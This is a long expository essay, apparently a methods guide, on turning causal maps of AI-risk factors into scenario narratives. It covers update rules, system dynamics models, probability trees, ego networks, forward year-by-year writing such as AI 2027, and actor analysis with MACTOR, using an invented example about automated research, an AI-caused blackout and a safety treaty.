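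The order of the other three factors affects the length of the story. If the computer goes through the factors in the order R, T, O, I and then V, it reaches the agreement before the public has reacted, and the agreement doesn't come into force until the third round. If a round is a year, the world spends two more years racing without an agreement.

Mathematicians would expect results like these. *Stability analysis of coupled map lattices at locally unstable fixed points*, a 2004 physics paper, describes updating every point at once as repeating a single mapping, and updating one point at a time as using a separate mapping for each point. The order of updates can't create or remove a resting point, because a combination in which no factor would change stays the same in any order. But the order can determine which resting point the scenario reaches, and whether it reaches one at all.

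In choosing the order in which to update the factors, the analyst makes an assumption about how quickly each one changes. Updating research first assumes that laboratories respond to rivalry before governments lose interest in it. That order seems more believable, since a firm can reorganise its research in months, while rivalry between great powers usually takes years to fade. But the analyst needs to write this judgement down and defend it like any arrow on the map, because the table of scores does not show it.

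She can also build slowness into the rule. Suppose each factor gets 1.5 extra points for staying as it is, and the computer updates all five at once from the same start. Rivalry lapses for one step and returns, research becomes automated, an incident follows, and public opposition rises. The agreement then gets 3 points from public opposition, loses 2 to rivalry and loses 1.5 to inertia. Its total is −0.5, so governments never sign. The map settles in the race without an agreement, a combination that failed the consistency test. Any inertia between 1 and 2 points gives the same result. She can therefore get a scenario in which governments stay stuck without changing the arrows, by making the reasonable assumption that a treaty is harder to start than to do without.

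### Stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics directly represents how fast things change. The modeller divides the map into stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which raise or lower them. The number of AI chips in data centres is a stock, and deliveries and retirements are its flows. A stock keeps its level until a flow changes it, so a stock such as rivalry can't vanish in one step and return in the next. The computer moves the model forward in small steps, such as a week, and the order of calculation hardly matters because little changes within each step.

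The modeller has to supply a rate for every flow and can add delays, such as the one behind Reddy's "Lagging Brake". If capability doubles every year and a law takes effect three years after the harm that prompted it, the law applies to systems eight times as capable as those that caused the harm. With a six-month delay, it would apply to systems about 1.4 times as capable.

Will Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), use the method to ask whether regulation could restrain AI development. They built the model in the program Insight Maker at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work in teams on research projects. It has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces that drive AI, "Perception" contains present harms and expected future ones, and "Response" contains public concern, activism, industry influence and the resulting regulation.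 Regulation then affects "Reality", the bottom layer.

The team began by writing plain-English stories about feedback loops in AI today. One group then looked for research that supported or contradicted the stories, while the other drew diagrams to connect them. The team turned a diagram into stocks and flows only once it made sense to them, because they had gotten stuck when they started in the software. They included a variable only if it helped complete a loop in one of the stories.

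Three of the stories go as follows:

- Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. It also helps safety research, but it makes the systems that need controlling more powerful at the same time.
- Evidence of danger has to pass through many stages before it becomes regulation. Defeatism among researchers or weak protection for whistleblowers can block it on the way, and open release of a model is hard to reverse.
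- Growth makes the economy dependent on AI and pays for lobbying against a pause, which permits more growth. Voluntary commitments make binding rules seem less necessary.

Users can adjust some settings, which the team chose with activists and policymakers in mind, and see how the projected curves change. People willing to edit the model itself can adjust more settings.

The main finding is that the path from a harm to a rule has many steps, and each can weaken and delay the pressure to regulate. If there are six steps and each passes on 70 percent of the pressure, only about 12 percent gets through. Petillo and colleagues conclude that anything that skips a step or shortens a delay could matter a lot, including transparency laws that look too weak to be useful. Some steps may also increase the pressure. The public could react more strongly than an incident deserves, or politicians could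 act before anyone demands it.

A small side model shows when a brake can stop a process that feeds on itself. One pair of equations that behaves as the team describes is C′ = a(C − L) and L′ = k(C − L), where C is capacity, L is whatever limits it, and a prime means the rate of change. Capacity accelerates according to the gap between the two, and the limiter grows according to the same gap. The gap itself changes at the rate (a − k)(C − L), so it closes only if k is larger than a. With a = 0.5, capacity starting at 1 and the limiter at 0:

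| k | Capacity after 3 years | After 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 | Levels off at 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | Grows by 0.5 a year for ever |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 9.6 | Grows exponentially |

The graph's shape depends on whether regulation responds to the gap faster than capacity does, while the starting level and overall speed affect only its scale. After three years the three worlds look much alike, so a government watching capacity alone would struggle to tell whether its regulation would work.

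Petillo and colleagues describe the full model's results as somewhat arbitrary because it rests on many uncertain and often controversial claims. All its variables run from 0 to 1, and many of its assumptions break down when capability reaches 1, which means full AGI. The model represents major incidents only as a steady "incident rate", though the events that anger the public are sudden and unpredictable. Petillo and colleagues haven't yet varied the settings systematically to see which results hold up. They say the diagram matters more to them than the model's output, which they use mainly as a consistency check.

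They also revise the model when it produces something they find implausible. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in their reasoning, but it means a believable curve is no evidence for the model, because they would have changed the model if the curve had seemed implausible. The revisions could also remove the surprises that a scenario writer most wants to hear about.

### Probabilities on the map

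In a probabilistic map, the analyst gives each factor a chance of being in each state, depending on the states of the factors that point to it. In the five-factor example, research and the agreement both affect the incident, so she needs four probabilities for it, one for each combination of the two. Suppose the chance of an incident is 40 percent with automated research and no agreement, 30 percent with both, 10 percent with neither, and 5 percent with only an agreement. Suppose also that research has a 60 percent chance of being automated, and that an agreement has a 20 percent chance if it is and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The chance of an incident is then 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3) + 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.05), or about 26 percent.

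The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of influences, and a factor with ten two-state influences needs 1,024 probabilities. The usual form, a Bayesian network, also can't contain loops. Such networks therefore have no dynamics, according to *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026), which maps the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. But the analyst can copy every factor for each year and let this year's factors depend on last year's. The five-factor map needs 16 probabilities for this, which she can reuse every year if she believes they don't change.

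The most ambitious attempt to treat AI risk this way is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which summarizes a project that combined the main disputes about catastrophic AI risk in one diagram. The project built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Its own diagram starts with arguments from analogy, such as comparisons with human evolution, then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and how abruptly progress might come. After that, it covers whether training could produce systems with objectives of their own, how much safety research would help, and how things could go wrong.

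Its arrows differ from those of a factor map. An arrow from A to B means that knowing about A should change one's estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. This helps in sorting out a debate, because the diagram can include an argument from analogy, which doesn't cause anything. But it makes the diagram less useful for writing a story, since the arrows follow the order of reasoning, which may not be the order of events.

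The team built the diagram in Analytica, a program that could calculate the likelihood of various disasters from probability estimates. They planned to get the estimates from experts, run many random simulations, and use the results to compare, for example, different approaches to safety research. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth and last post in the project's online series, explains that the team hadn't got that far because experts disagreed about what the terms meant. Asking experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if they mean different things by it or some reject the concept.

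The team therefore went back a step and asked people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. It had tried this on its own members but not on outside experts, and it hadn't found a way to summarise the results without describing them at length. It wanted to add "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasting and the chance that the diagram itself was wrong. It also conceded that the diagram might be more useful than any numbers in it.

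Later models produced numbers by addressing much narrower questions. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), Martin, Chrisman and Englander built an Analytica model of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step argument that advanced AI could be an existential risk, with a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. In *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), Herrington describes a web page, also from AI Safety Camp, where visitors fill in a tree of probabilities. The branches cover whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely, whether one system or several cause most of the danger, whether a single dangerous system has any internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the harm.

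The page also shows which disagreements matter. In Herrington's example, one person gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in a world with several powerful AI systems, and another gives 15 percent. If the first adopted the second's figure, her overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that she considers that world 44 percent likely. The tree's makers had assumed that dangerous AI would want to do harm. Building the tree led them to think it much more likely than before that a well-meaning system could cause a disaster by mistake.

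Readers objected to the choice of branches. One thought it irrelevant whether an AI system has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about the speed of progress, the success of current safety techniques and the reaction of governments. Herrington answered that a structure for everyone will contain parts that are meaningless to some and essential to others. That is fair, but it means readers can use the tree to locate a disagreement only if somebody has made a branch for it. Like the MTAIR diagram, the tree has no loops, so it can't show an early accident leading to a treaty that prevents a later one.

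### Explicit or falsely precise

Critics of all these methods say that numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. "Public grievance 0.6" sounds like a measurement, though nobody has measured anything. Petillo and colleagues answer that they had the opposite experience. When they had to make their assumptions exact enough to calculate with, they grew uncomfortable with some that had seemed harmless, and they became aware of more things they didn't know.

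The answer is convincing about the people who build a model, but less so about those who see only the finished graph. A minister who gets one curve doesn't feel the discomfort the builders felt. It would help to show several curves under different settings, and to let people enter ranges, as Herrington's page does when it accepts 50 to 70 percent instead of 60.

*Discussion*, a chapter of a thesis on modelling AI risk, replies that an expert who calls something "highly likely" is already reasoning with probabilities and merely hides them from criticism. It adds that precision often isn't needed, since it may be enough to know whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.9, and varying the numbers shows where more precision would matter. This is mostly right, but not every verbal description has a probability behind it. In *Are we locked into p(doom)*, a participant in the Safety Camp project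 describes a version of the tree with a branch for conditions in the outside world. The branch had only two entries, and both could reasonably count as already certain, which made giving them probabilities "all but meaningless".

People also disagree about whether breaking a risk into parts makes the estimates more accurate. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a method that divides a danger such as cyberattacks into scenarios. For each scenario, experts estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm it does. A commenter asked whether it would be more accurate to show experts what a new AI model can do and ask them directly for the annual risk. Krys, one of the modellers, replied that experts in their workshops found narrower questions easier to answer. But easier questions don't necessarily produce more accurate answers, and errors in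 many small estimates can add up when the modeller combines them. Comparing both kinds of estimate with later losses would show which is more accurate, at least for common cyberattacks.

The five-factor example points to a danger for scenario writers that these replies overlook. The analyst could vary all her scores, give each a range and publish everything, and still not discover that the ending depends on the order of updating, because the order isn't one of the scores. She has to vary the rule as well as the scores and see which results stay the same. In every run here that settled under the present-or-absent rule, research and rivalry were either both present or both absent, and the same was true of the incident and public opposition. A writer can use those pairs with some confidence that they follow from the map's logic. Whether governments sign the agreement depended on the rule, so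 the writer has to decide that from evidence about how governments behave.

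## From the map to a plot

Running the map through time gives only an outline, such as "research becomes automated, an incident happens, public opposition rises". A reader also needs to know which laboratory automated what work, what went wrong and who was angry. Writers turn factors into events in four main ways: they work outward from one factor at a time, follow a single chain of arrows, build a network of events as a group, or write year by year.

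### Working outward from one factor

An ego network is one node of a network, its direct neighbours and the links among them. Social scientists use the term for a person and the people she knows, but it also applies to factors on a map. Lavoix builds her narratives with ego networks, using a feature that network programs offer.

The writer starts with a finished map and a state for each factor. She picks a factor, displays its ego network, and writes a passage about how the neighbours affect the factor, how it affects them and how they affect one another. Then she moves to one of the neighbours and does the same. Each passage covers only part of the map, but if she visits every factor, she can't overlook an arrow.

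In *The Chronicles of Everstate*, Lavoix tried this on an imaginary country that stands for any modern state. According to the Red Team Analysis Society's *Everstate's characteristics* (2019), the story begins with the five variables that have the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that scores a variable highly if it is linked to other high-scoring variables. Lavoix gave each variable a fairly mild value so that Everstate would resemble many real countries at the time, then checked whether the values were consistent with each other, but only between linked variables.

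This saves a lot of work. On a map of 25 factors that is about 20 percent full, only about 108 of the 300 pairs of factors have a direct link. But the shortcut is safe only if the factors in between are on the list too. In the five-factor example, automated research (R) and public opposition (O) have no direct link. A writer who began with those two and left out the incident (I) would have no reason to question a world where AI systems do most of the research and the public doesn't object.

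The chronicle has its own calendar, "Evertime", because Lavoix thought nobody knew enough about the speed of political processes to give real dates. Readers get the order of events and can adjust the timing to their own views. This is honest about the uncertainty, but it doesn't help a planner who has to know whether a law can be in place before the danger arrives.

In the Red Team Analysis Society's *2212 EVT*, the state has become less efficient and is failing to keep its citizens secure, the economy is weakening, and elite groups are fighting to keep their status. People notice, but most think the trouble will pass. This is believable, but it is mostly a list of changes in factors, and hardly anyone does anything specific. The plot is more specific in the next instalment, *2213*, where the government adopts the conclusions of a "Mamominarch Commission" and cuts public spending drastically.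 The society calls this a first scenario, so the story branches at somebody's decision. As the instalments multiplied, a reader pointed out that newcomers were getting lost, and the society's *Navigating the Chronicles of Everstate* (2012) supplied a map of the posts.

Lavoix herself thinks that writing a whole narrative this way is likely to be "too painstaking" for analysts to do systematically. She recommends ego networks as a guide and as a fallback when the writer gets stuck, and suggests that AI might make fuller use of them. Some arithmetic supports her view. If the 120 arrows on a 25-factor map are placed at random, an average factor has about nine neighbours and an ego network of about 24 arrows. A writer who went through all 25 ego networks once would read about 600 arrows, seeing each one about five times.

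The choice of starting factor also matters more than one might expect. These are the ego networks in the five-factor example, where V is state rivalry and T is the binding safety agreement:

| Starting factor | Neighbours | Arrows included (of 8) | Feedback loops included |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, rivalry | R, T | 4 | Both reinforcing loops |
| R, automated research | V, T, I | 6 | Both reinforcing loops |
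| T, agreement | V, R, I, O | 8 | All four |
| I, incident | R, T, O | 5 | Both dampening loops |
| O, public opposition | T, I | 3 | One dampening loop |

The ego network of an incident, which seems a natural place to begin a story, leaves out rivalry, the factor with the highest influence on the whole map. A writer who began there would have an accident, a public outcry and a treaty that slows research, but no reason why laboratories automated their research or why governments hadn't signed the treaty earlier. A colleague who used the same map just as correctly but began with research would get an arms race and no public to stop it.

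Starting from the factor the question is about helps here, because the agreement has links to all the others. But its ego network is therefore the whole map, so the technique no longer breaks the work into smaller pieces. Including the neighbours' neighbours has the same effect, and on the randomly scattered 25-factor map it would take in nearly everything. So ego networks are most useful for local problems. For example, a writer who doesn't know what should follow an incident can look up its neighbours and find that she has forgotten the public.

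### Following a chain of arrows

A quicker way to get a plot is to choose one route through the map and ignore everything else at first. The writer takes a starting factor and the factor her question is about, finds a chain of arrows between them, and invents an event for each arrow. She also dates each event, which makes her decide how long each influence takes to act. For each arrow, she can ask how exactly one event would lead to the next, which group could make it happen, by what means, and why that group would want to. List (2007) has workshop participants answer these questions in *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*.

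Suppose the question is still whether governments will put binding limits on automated AI research by 2035. The longest chain in the five-factor example that bears on it runs from rivalry through research, the incident and public opposition to the agreement. One possible outline is this:

| Date | Arrow | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Start: rivalry is high | Two governments each announce a national programme to lead the world in AI. |
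| 2028 | V→R | The largest laboratory in one country, afraid of falling behind, lets AI systems design, run and check most of its experiments. |
| March 2030 | R→I | A model that no person has examined closely shuts down part of an electricity grid for four days, causing 6 billion dollars of damage. |
| 2031 | I→O | An inquiry publishes emails in which managers cancel human reviews to save time. Opposition to advanced AI becomes an election issue. |
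| 2033 | O→T | The two governments sign a binding agreement that limits how much research AI systems may do without human approval. |

The map gives the order of these events but not their dates. If each of the four arrows represents a delay of one to three years, the agreement arrives between 2031 and 2039. The answer to the question therefore depends on the delays the writer has chosen, and she should explain her choices.

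She should next look at the arrows that are not on the chain. Rivalry also makes an agreement less likely in a single step, so this influence may well act sooner than the long chain. The outline could have the two governments open talks in 2029 and break them off because neither will let inspectors into its data centres. That would explain why they sign only after a disaster. Once the agreement is in force, it holds research back by 2 points while rivalry pushes research forward by 3, so the last chapter shouldn't show laboratories returning to the working methods of 2026.

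Searching for events can also expose gaps in the map. Suppose the writer decides that the blackout at first looks like an attack by the other country. Voters might then demand faster AI development instead of less of it, but the map has no arrow from the incident to rivalry. She can choose a different event or add the arrow. If she adds it with a strength of +2, the same two combinations pass the consistency test as before, so the test would not have revealed the gap. But the arrow matters for the story, because an accident could now restart a race that had died down.

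The last row of the outline has a similar gap. The blackout and the election take place in one country, but two governments must sign the agreement. The arrow "Public opposition makes an agreement more likely" is plausible, but List's questions show how much it leaves open. The second government needs its own motive. It may be losing the race and want to slow it, or it may run the same model in its own power stations.

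The technique's main weakness is that the writer chooses the chain. On a map of 25 factors with 120 arrows placed at random, about 17 chains of exactly four arrows connect any two factors, and about 68 chains of five arrows do. Nobody will write them all, and writers probably choose the most dramatic or familiar one. A reader who sees only the finished outline can't tell how many others there were. Writing at least one more outline with the opposite ending would be fairer. In the five-factor example, that could be a story in which the talks of 2029 fail and no later disaster revives them.

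### A network of small scenarios

List wanted to do away with the small set of separate futures. He cites a 1997 study that used two axes, interactive or passive computing and mass or minority use, to produce four scenarios for information technology in 2000. All four came true at once, because the web was interactive in some ways and passive in others, and offered something for both the majority and minorities. List also objects that conventional scenarios have no connections with one another and take a long time to produce (more than a year at Shell), which makes them hard to change when something unexpected happens.

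His scenario network mapping links many small scenarios, more than one of which may come true. About 20 people from as many interest groups as possible contribute their knowledge in four half-day workshops. They need no experience of scenario planning.

The basic unit is an event tree, which List adapted from a planning method of the German aid agency GTZ. The event is the trunk, its causes are the roots and its outcomes are the branches. List assumes that every event has more than one cause and usually more than one outcome. In the example, the roots of the blackout might be automated research, the cancelled reviews and the power companies' decision to install an untested model. Its branches might include the public outcry and insurers' refusal to cover AI systems, which isn't on the factor map.

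The group builds the network in three stages:

1. It works forward from the present, starting a little in the past because people may disagree even about the present.
2. It chooses a few different paths to the end date and works back along each of them. A group of service clubs, for instance, chose minimal change, a businesslike reorganisation, and a return to the clubs' original purpose.
3. It adds event trees wherever they seem most relevant or most likely to cause trouble, and connects them, so that the outcome of one event becomes a cause of another.

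A workshop series typically collects about 200 events, which is more than anyone can take in, so the group merges them into 40 or 50 larger ones. For each arrow, it then asks who would act, how and why. The answers form a second layer, made up of motives, which usually has fewer entries than there are arrows because one group's motive explains many of its actions. A third layer holds the values and world views behind the motives. List expects events to change quickly, intentions more slowly, and values only with a new generation. Participants can also work upwards from the lower layers, asking what else a group with these motives might do.

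An arrow on a factor map can act repeatedly, so a loop returns to where it started. In List's event network, time runs from left to right, so a loop has to become a series of separate events. For example, a factor map might include a loop in which a successful agreement reduces incidents and so loses public support. The network would need the signing in 2033, several quiet years, a campaign to relax the rules and perhaps a withdrawal in 2041. Writing out these events takes more work than drawing the loop, but each one is already part of a plot.

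The workshops leave little time for any of it. If a half day is four hours, the group has 16 hours for about 200 events, or under five minutes each, even if it spends no time on the arrows. Someone then has to choose which route through the finished network to tell as a story. If 40 events stand in eight columns of five, and each leads to two events in the next column, there are 640 routes from the present to the end date. The claims that the method is quick and suits beginners come from its inventor, so they need independent confirmation.

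Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed the method for AI in 2019. They preferred it to other ways of drawing the competing routes to human-level AI because each scenario in it is a whole made of smaller parts and is also part of something larger. This suits technology quite well. For example, a machine that understands everyday physics would be an achievement in itself, a combination of many smaller advances and a step towards human-level AI.

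They admit that people typically use such maps for things like market forces and the pace of research, not for the components of a technology. They write that their best evidence for the new techniques is that the 2009 roadmap workshop failed with an older one. But that only shows the older technique didn't work, and a workshop whose members each favour their own line of research could fail with List's method too. They also mention a successful extension of the method to sustainable innovation in companies, which is better evidence, though from a different field.

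The 2019 paper contains a plan for the mapping but no map. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) consulted experts using a different method, the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. They asked which questions and methods researchers should prioritize. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. The study produced a research agenda and did not test whether scenario network mapping works for AI.

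### Writing the years in order

The most common way to write a detailed AI scenario is to describe next year, take that description as given, and then describe the year after it. This method doesn't use the arrows on a causal map.

The Centre for Future Generations combined this with its table of nine yes-or-no parameters. Each narrative already had a set of answers, and the team drafted a year-by-year history to match, because it thought that changes from one year to the next could alter the strategic situation. The team had to account for the parameters that mattered in each scenario, including those answered "no". If a scenario contained no powerful open-weight model, for instance, the team had to explain why nobody had released one.

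When scenarios began in much the same way, the team gave them the same opening and let them diverge at a distinctive event. Both endings of The Plateau include a large training run in 2027. In A Bright Winter, the run yields little, developers stop training bigger models, and progress stalls in 2028. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run goes better at first, but cyber incidents later slow progress. Readers learn the common part once and can see exactly where the two histories separate. Governments can also watch for the result of such a run as an early sign of which way things are going.

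Drafting a scenario year by year can bring back factors that the team removed from its table. The centre classed a Chinese move against Taiwan as too far upstream to be a core parameter, but an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains in its Hot War ending. An invasion is easy to place in a particular year of a story, whereas adding it to the table would have doubled the number of combinations.

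Scenarios that share an opening also share its mistakes, so a surprise in the first year can make several of them out of date at once. The centre had to revise its drafts during the eight-month project to keep up with real events. Dates are also hard to keep consistent across ten endings. In the notes on automated research, a "Nova Breach" interrupts the Diplomacy scenarios in late 2027, while the notes on computing power put the major incident in 2028. These may be a cause and its delayed effect, or the same event with two dates.

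The map can help a writer decide where to branch. In the five-factor example's race without a treaty, the agreement has the lowest score of the five factors, so it is the closest call. A writer who wants two endings could have the governments sign in 2033 in one and fail to sign in the other. An earlier branch could depend on whether laboratories automate their research before governments lose interest in the contest, since the order of updating decided that in the runs above.

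### Asking what would happen next

The centre knew roughly where each of its stories had to end, but Kokotajlo (2021) set out to write *What 2026 looks like* without knowing how it would end. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued to 2026, intending to go on until the story reached some final outcome for humanity. He argued that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has chosen, whereas real events don't unfold towards a chosen ending.

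He wrote the text for a workshop on short, concrete stories about the future, which he called vignettes. He thought serious discussion of AI had become too abstract, with terms like "multipolar takeoff" that leave out dates, durations and amounts. He found the writing hard. He had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and keep asking what would really happen to make the story realistic. At several points he concluded that a development seemed implausible but couldn't think of anything better.

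Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writing a scenario gives him things an ordinary forecast wouldn't. When he writes out a possibility he had dismissed as crazy, he may find that each step makes sense, or he may find plot holes he can't fix in one he believed. Writing also raises questions that nobody has asked. He didn't wonder how chatbots would come to see themselves and their place in the world until he reached the relevant part of the 2021 story. He regards such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts.

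Kokotajlo and colleagues used a very similar method to write *AI 2027*. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They say they drew on extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The events stayed the same, but readers may well believe a vivid story more readily than a dull one with the same events.

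The team wrote the more hopeful of the two endings afterwards, because it also wanted to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point. It began that branch with a destination in mind, which is closer to the backwards writing that Kokotajlo had criticised. The branch is still useful, but a reader who sees the two endings side by side could easily miss that they have different standing as guesses about the future.

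Writing forwards can also make a story smoother than the future will probably be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a major shock each year. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave the shock out every time. That is the best guess for any single year, but the chance of at least one shock over eight years is 57 percent. She could avoid this problem by rolling dice for some of the steps and writing several drafts. Tabletop exercises, which the *AI 2027* team also used, add surprises that other people come up with.

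Other people can test a forward draft stage by stage. At the event described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, and reviewed one another's work in groups of three. The reviewers imagined that the story had come true up to a given stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive and the chances of humanity losing power and of a good future. If a reviewer's estimates change sharply between the second and third stages, the group can focus its discussion on the events of the third.

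The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies forward writing to policy proposals. The organisation, which Kokotajlo founded, thinks that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. For example, a writer testing a safety agreement between two governments has to answer questions that many policy papers never reach, such as why both governments sign, who inspects the data centres, and what happens when one side suspects the other of cheating.

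### What a map adds to a forward draft

None of this requires a map, and Kokotajlo's essay shows how far a well-informed writer can get by asking one question repeatedly. But the question is broad, and people answer it with whatever comes to mind first. A map turns it into a checklist. In the five-factor example, the writer can go through the eight arrows at the end of each year in the scenario and ask whether each influence has had time to act. From 2027 to 2034, that makes 64 small questions, which she could answer in an afternoon.

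The checklist is most useful for slow effects. A writer tends to stop a story about an agreement when the leaders sign it, because that feels like an ending. The loop through which a successful agreement loses support would remind her to continue and ask whether the public will still care in 2040. A map also helps a second writer add a branch, because it shows which assumptions the first writer meant to keep.

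The work grows steeply with the size of the map. After drawing a 25-factor map, the writer would have to answer 960 questions to check its 120 arrows for each of eight years. That amounts to filling in a form, and the prose is likely to read that way. It may also start to resemble the early Everstate instalments, in which factors rise and fall and very few people appear.

A fixed map can also limit the story. Its arrows keep the same strength throughout, but influences change as people learn from events. After the blackout of 2030, laboratories might bring back human reviews, and automated research would then cause fewer incidents than the +2 on the map implies. The list of factors is also complete before the writing starts. Kokotajlo's question about how chatbots see themselves could not have come from a map he drew in advance, because he hadn't yet thought of it.

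Someone who knows the subject and wants a single detailed storyline is probably better off writing first and drawing the map afterwards. She can then go through her draft for causal claims, as Axelrod's coders did with political documents. *What 2026 looks like* contains many. In 2024 the chip shortage eases because manufacturers have had time to build new factories, and in 2026 it returns because useful AI assistants have revived demand. This is a dampening loop with a delay, which a writer can draw and check against how long a factory takes to build.

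The same exercise turns up arrows that the writer may have meant but didn't state. In Kokotajlo's 2026, AI-powered propaganda has become very effective, the rules against it are patchy and poorly enforced, and Western governments are paralysed because their politicians are products of the same propaganda. He doesn't say that the paralysis is why the rules are so weak. If it is, the propaganda helps keep the rules against it weak, and this reinforcing loop makes the problem much harder to solve than if its parts were separate.

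## Organising the story around actors

A plot needs actors as well as factors. The outline of the five-factor example ended in 2033, when public opposition (O) led two governments to sign a binding safety agreement (T). The map shows this as one arrow with a strength of +3. In a story, officials have to draft the agreement, two leaders have to sign it, legislators have to ratify it, and laboratories have to obey it, and any of them can refuse.

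Actors can also go against the trend. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes two Soviet officers whose decisions probably prevented nuclear conflict. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine near Cuba, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. An analyst with a good causal map of the Cold War would have seen strong pressure towards war on both days, but could not have foreseen that one man would resist it.

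### Putting actors on the map

The Red Team Analysis Society lists three common problems in mapping: misidentifying factors, failing to specify actors objectively, and mixing actors and factors badly. If the analyst added "the laboratory" to the five-factor map as a sixth node, the plus and minus signs on its arrows would have no meaning, because a laboratory can't rise the way public opposition can. An arrow from the laboratory to the incident (I) could mean that it causes accidents, prevents them or hides them.

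It is cleaner to keep the actors in a separate list and note which factors each of them can change:

| Factor | Who can change it by choosing to |
|---|---|
| R, automated AI research | Laboratories, and governments that fund or restrict them |
| V, state rivalry | The two governments and their armed forces |
| T, binding safety agreement | The leaders who sign it and the legislators who ratify it |
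| I, serious AI incident | Nobody directly, though laboratories and their customers affect the odds |
| O, public opposition | Nobody directly, though campaigners, journalists and politicians try to |

The blackout in the outline doesn't need a villain, then, although a writer will be tempted to supply one.

Names also cause problems because they often imply how an actor will behave. Lavoix taught this step using the crisis in Ukraine, where one writer might call a group "separatists" and another might call it "terrorists", leading readers to expect different behaviour. People who campaign against advanced AI may call themselves a safety movement, while their opponents call them doomers. A writer can check a name by asking whether the actor would accept it. A name such as "leading laboratory" may also stop being accurate partway through the story.

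Lavoix also devotes an article to the "black box" actor. Scholars of international relations generally use that phrase for a state they treat as a single mind, ignoring the ministries and factions inside it. This is convenient, but it can hide internal conflicts that matter to the story. If a country's trade ministry wants a treaty and its army doesn't, the story may depend on which of them the president listens to.

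Actors respond to what they believe about the factors, and those beliefs may be wrong. The Red Team Analysis Society's *Strategic Intelligence Assessment for Ukraine* (2014) starts from the idea that the future emerges from the interactions of actors who each act on their own beliefs and goals and interpret the result in their own way. After the blackout, the laboratory might see an engineering fault, campaigners might see proof that they were right, and the rival government might expect to be blamed. Each belief leads to a different next chapter, even though the incident on the map is the same.

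### Allies and opponents in MACTOR

Arcade and colleagues report general agreement among foresight specialists that analysing actors' moves is a crucial step, perhaps the most important one, in preparing scenarios. They also report general regret that no systematic tool existed for it. Their answer is MACTOR, short for Matrix of Alliances and Conflicts: Tactics, Objectives and Recommendations. It has six stages:

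1. Write down each actor's plans, motives, constraints and means of action.
2. Identify the issues they will fight over and the objectives at stake in each.
3. Record where each actor stands on each objective, and who agrees with whom.
4. Rank each actor's priorities and consider which alliances and conflicts are likely.
5. Assess who has power over whom, and work out what each actor should do.
6. Turn the open questions into hypotheses and build scenarios around them.

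The first stage produces a square table with the actors along both sides. Each diagonal cell holds an actor's aims, and the remaining cells hold the means one actor could use against another. People rarely reveal their own strategy, so Arcade and colleagues recommend asking them about everybody else's and piecing together the many partly true accounts.

The later stages use numbers. *Data gathering for actor analyses* (Rees and MacDonell, 2017) describes the two tables that the analyst fills in. One records whether each actor is for (+), neutral about (0) or against (−) each objective, and how much it cares, from 0 to 4. The other records how much influence each actor has over each of the others, also from 0 to 4.

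This invented case is set in 2031 and follows the outline of the five-factor example. The inquiry into the blackout has just published the emails about the cancelled reviews. State A is ahead of State B in AI and is home to the laboratory that caused the blackout. The movement campaigns against advanced AI in State A.

| Actor | Agreement in force | State A stays ahead | No further serious incident |
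|---|---|---|---|
| State A | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| State B | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| Laboratory | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Movement | +4 | 0 | +4 |

To find likely allies, the analyst takes two actors and lists the objectives that both support or both oppose. For each objective, she averages how much the two care about it, and then she adds up the averages. She does the same for the objectives that one supports and the other opposes.

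| Pair | Shared aims | Opposed aims |
|---|---|---|
| State A and laboratory | 8 | 0 |
| State B and movement | 6 | 0 |
| State A and movement | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Laboratory and movement | 3 | 3.5 |
| State A and State B | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| State B and laboratory | 2 | 6 |

State A and its laboratory are close, as expected, but the movement's nearest ally is State B, the foreign government that State A fears. A writer could make a good chapter from this, in which State A's politicians accuse the campaigners of working for State B and the campaigners have to decide whether to accept its support. The factor map contains nothing about this. All four actors also want to avoid another incident, so talks might begin with sharing information about accidents and only later reach limits on research.

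The influence table shows how much the actor in each row can affect the actor in each column.

| From ↓ to → | State A | State B | Laboratory | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| State B | 2 | | 1 | 0 | 3 |
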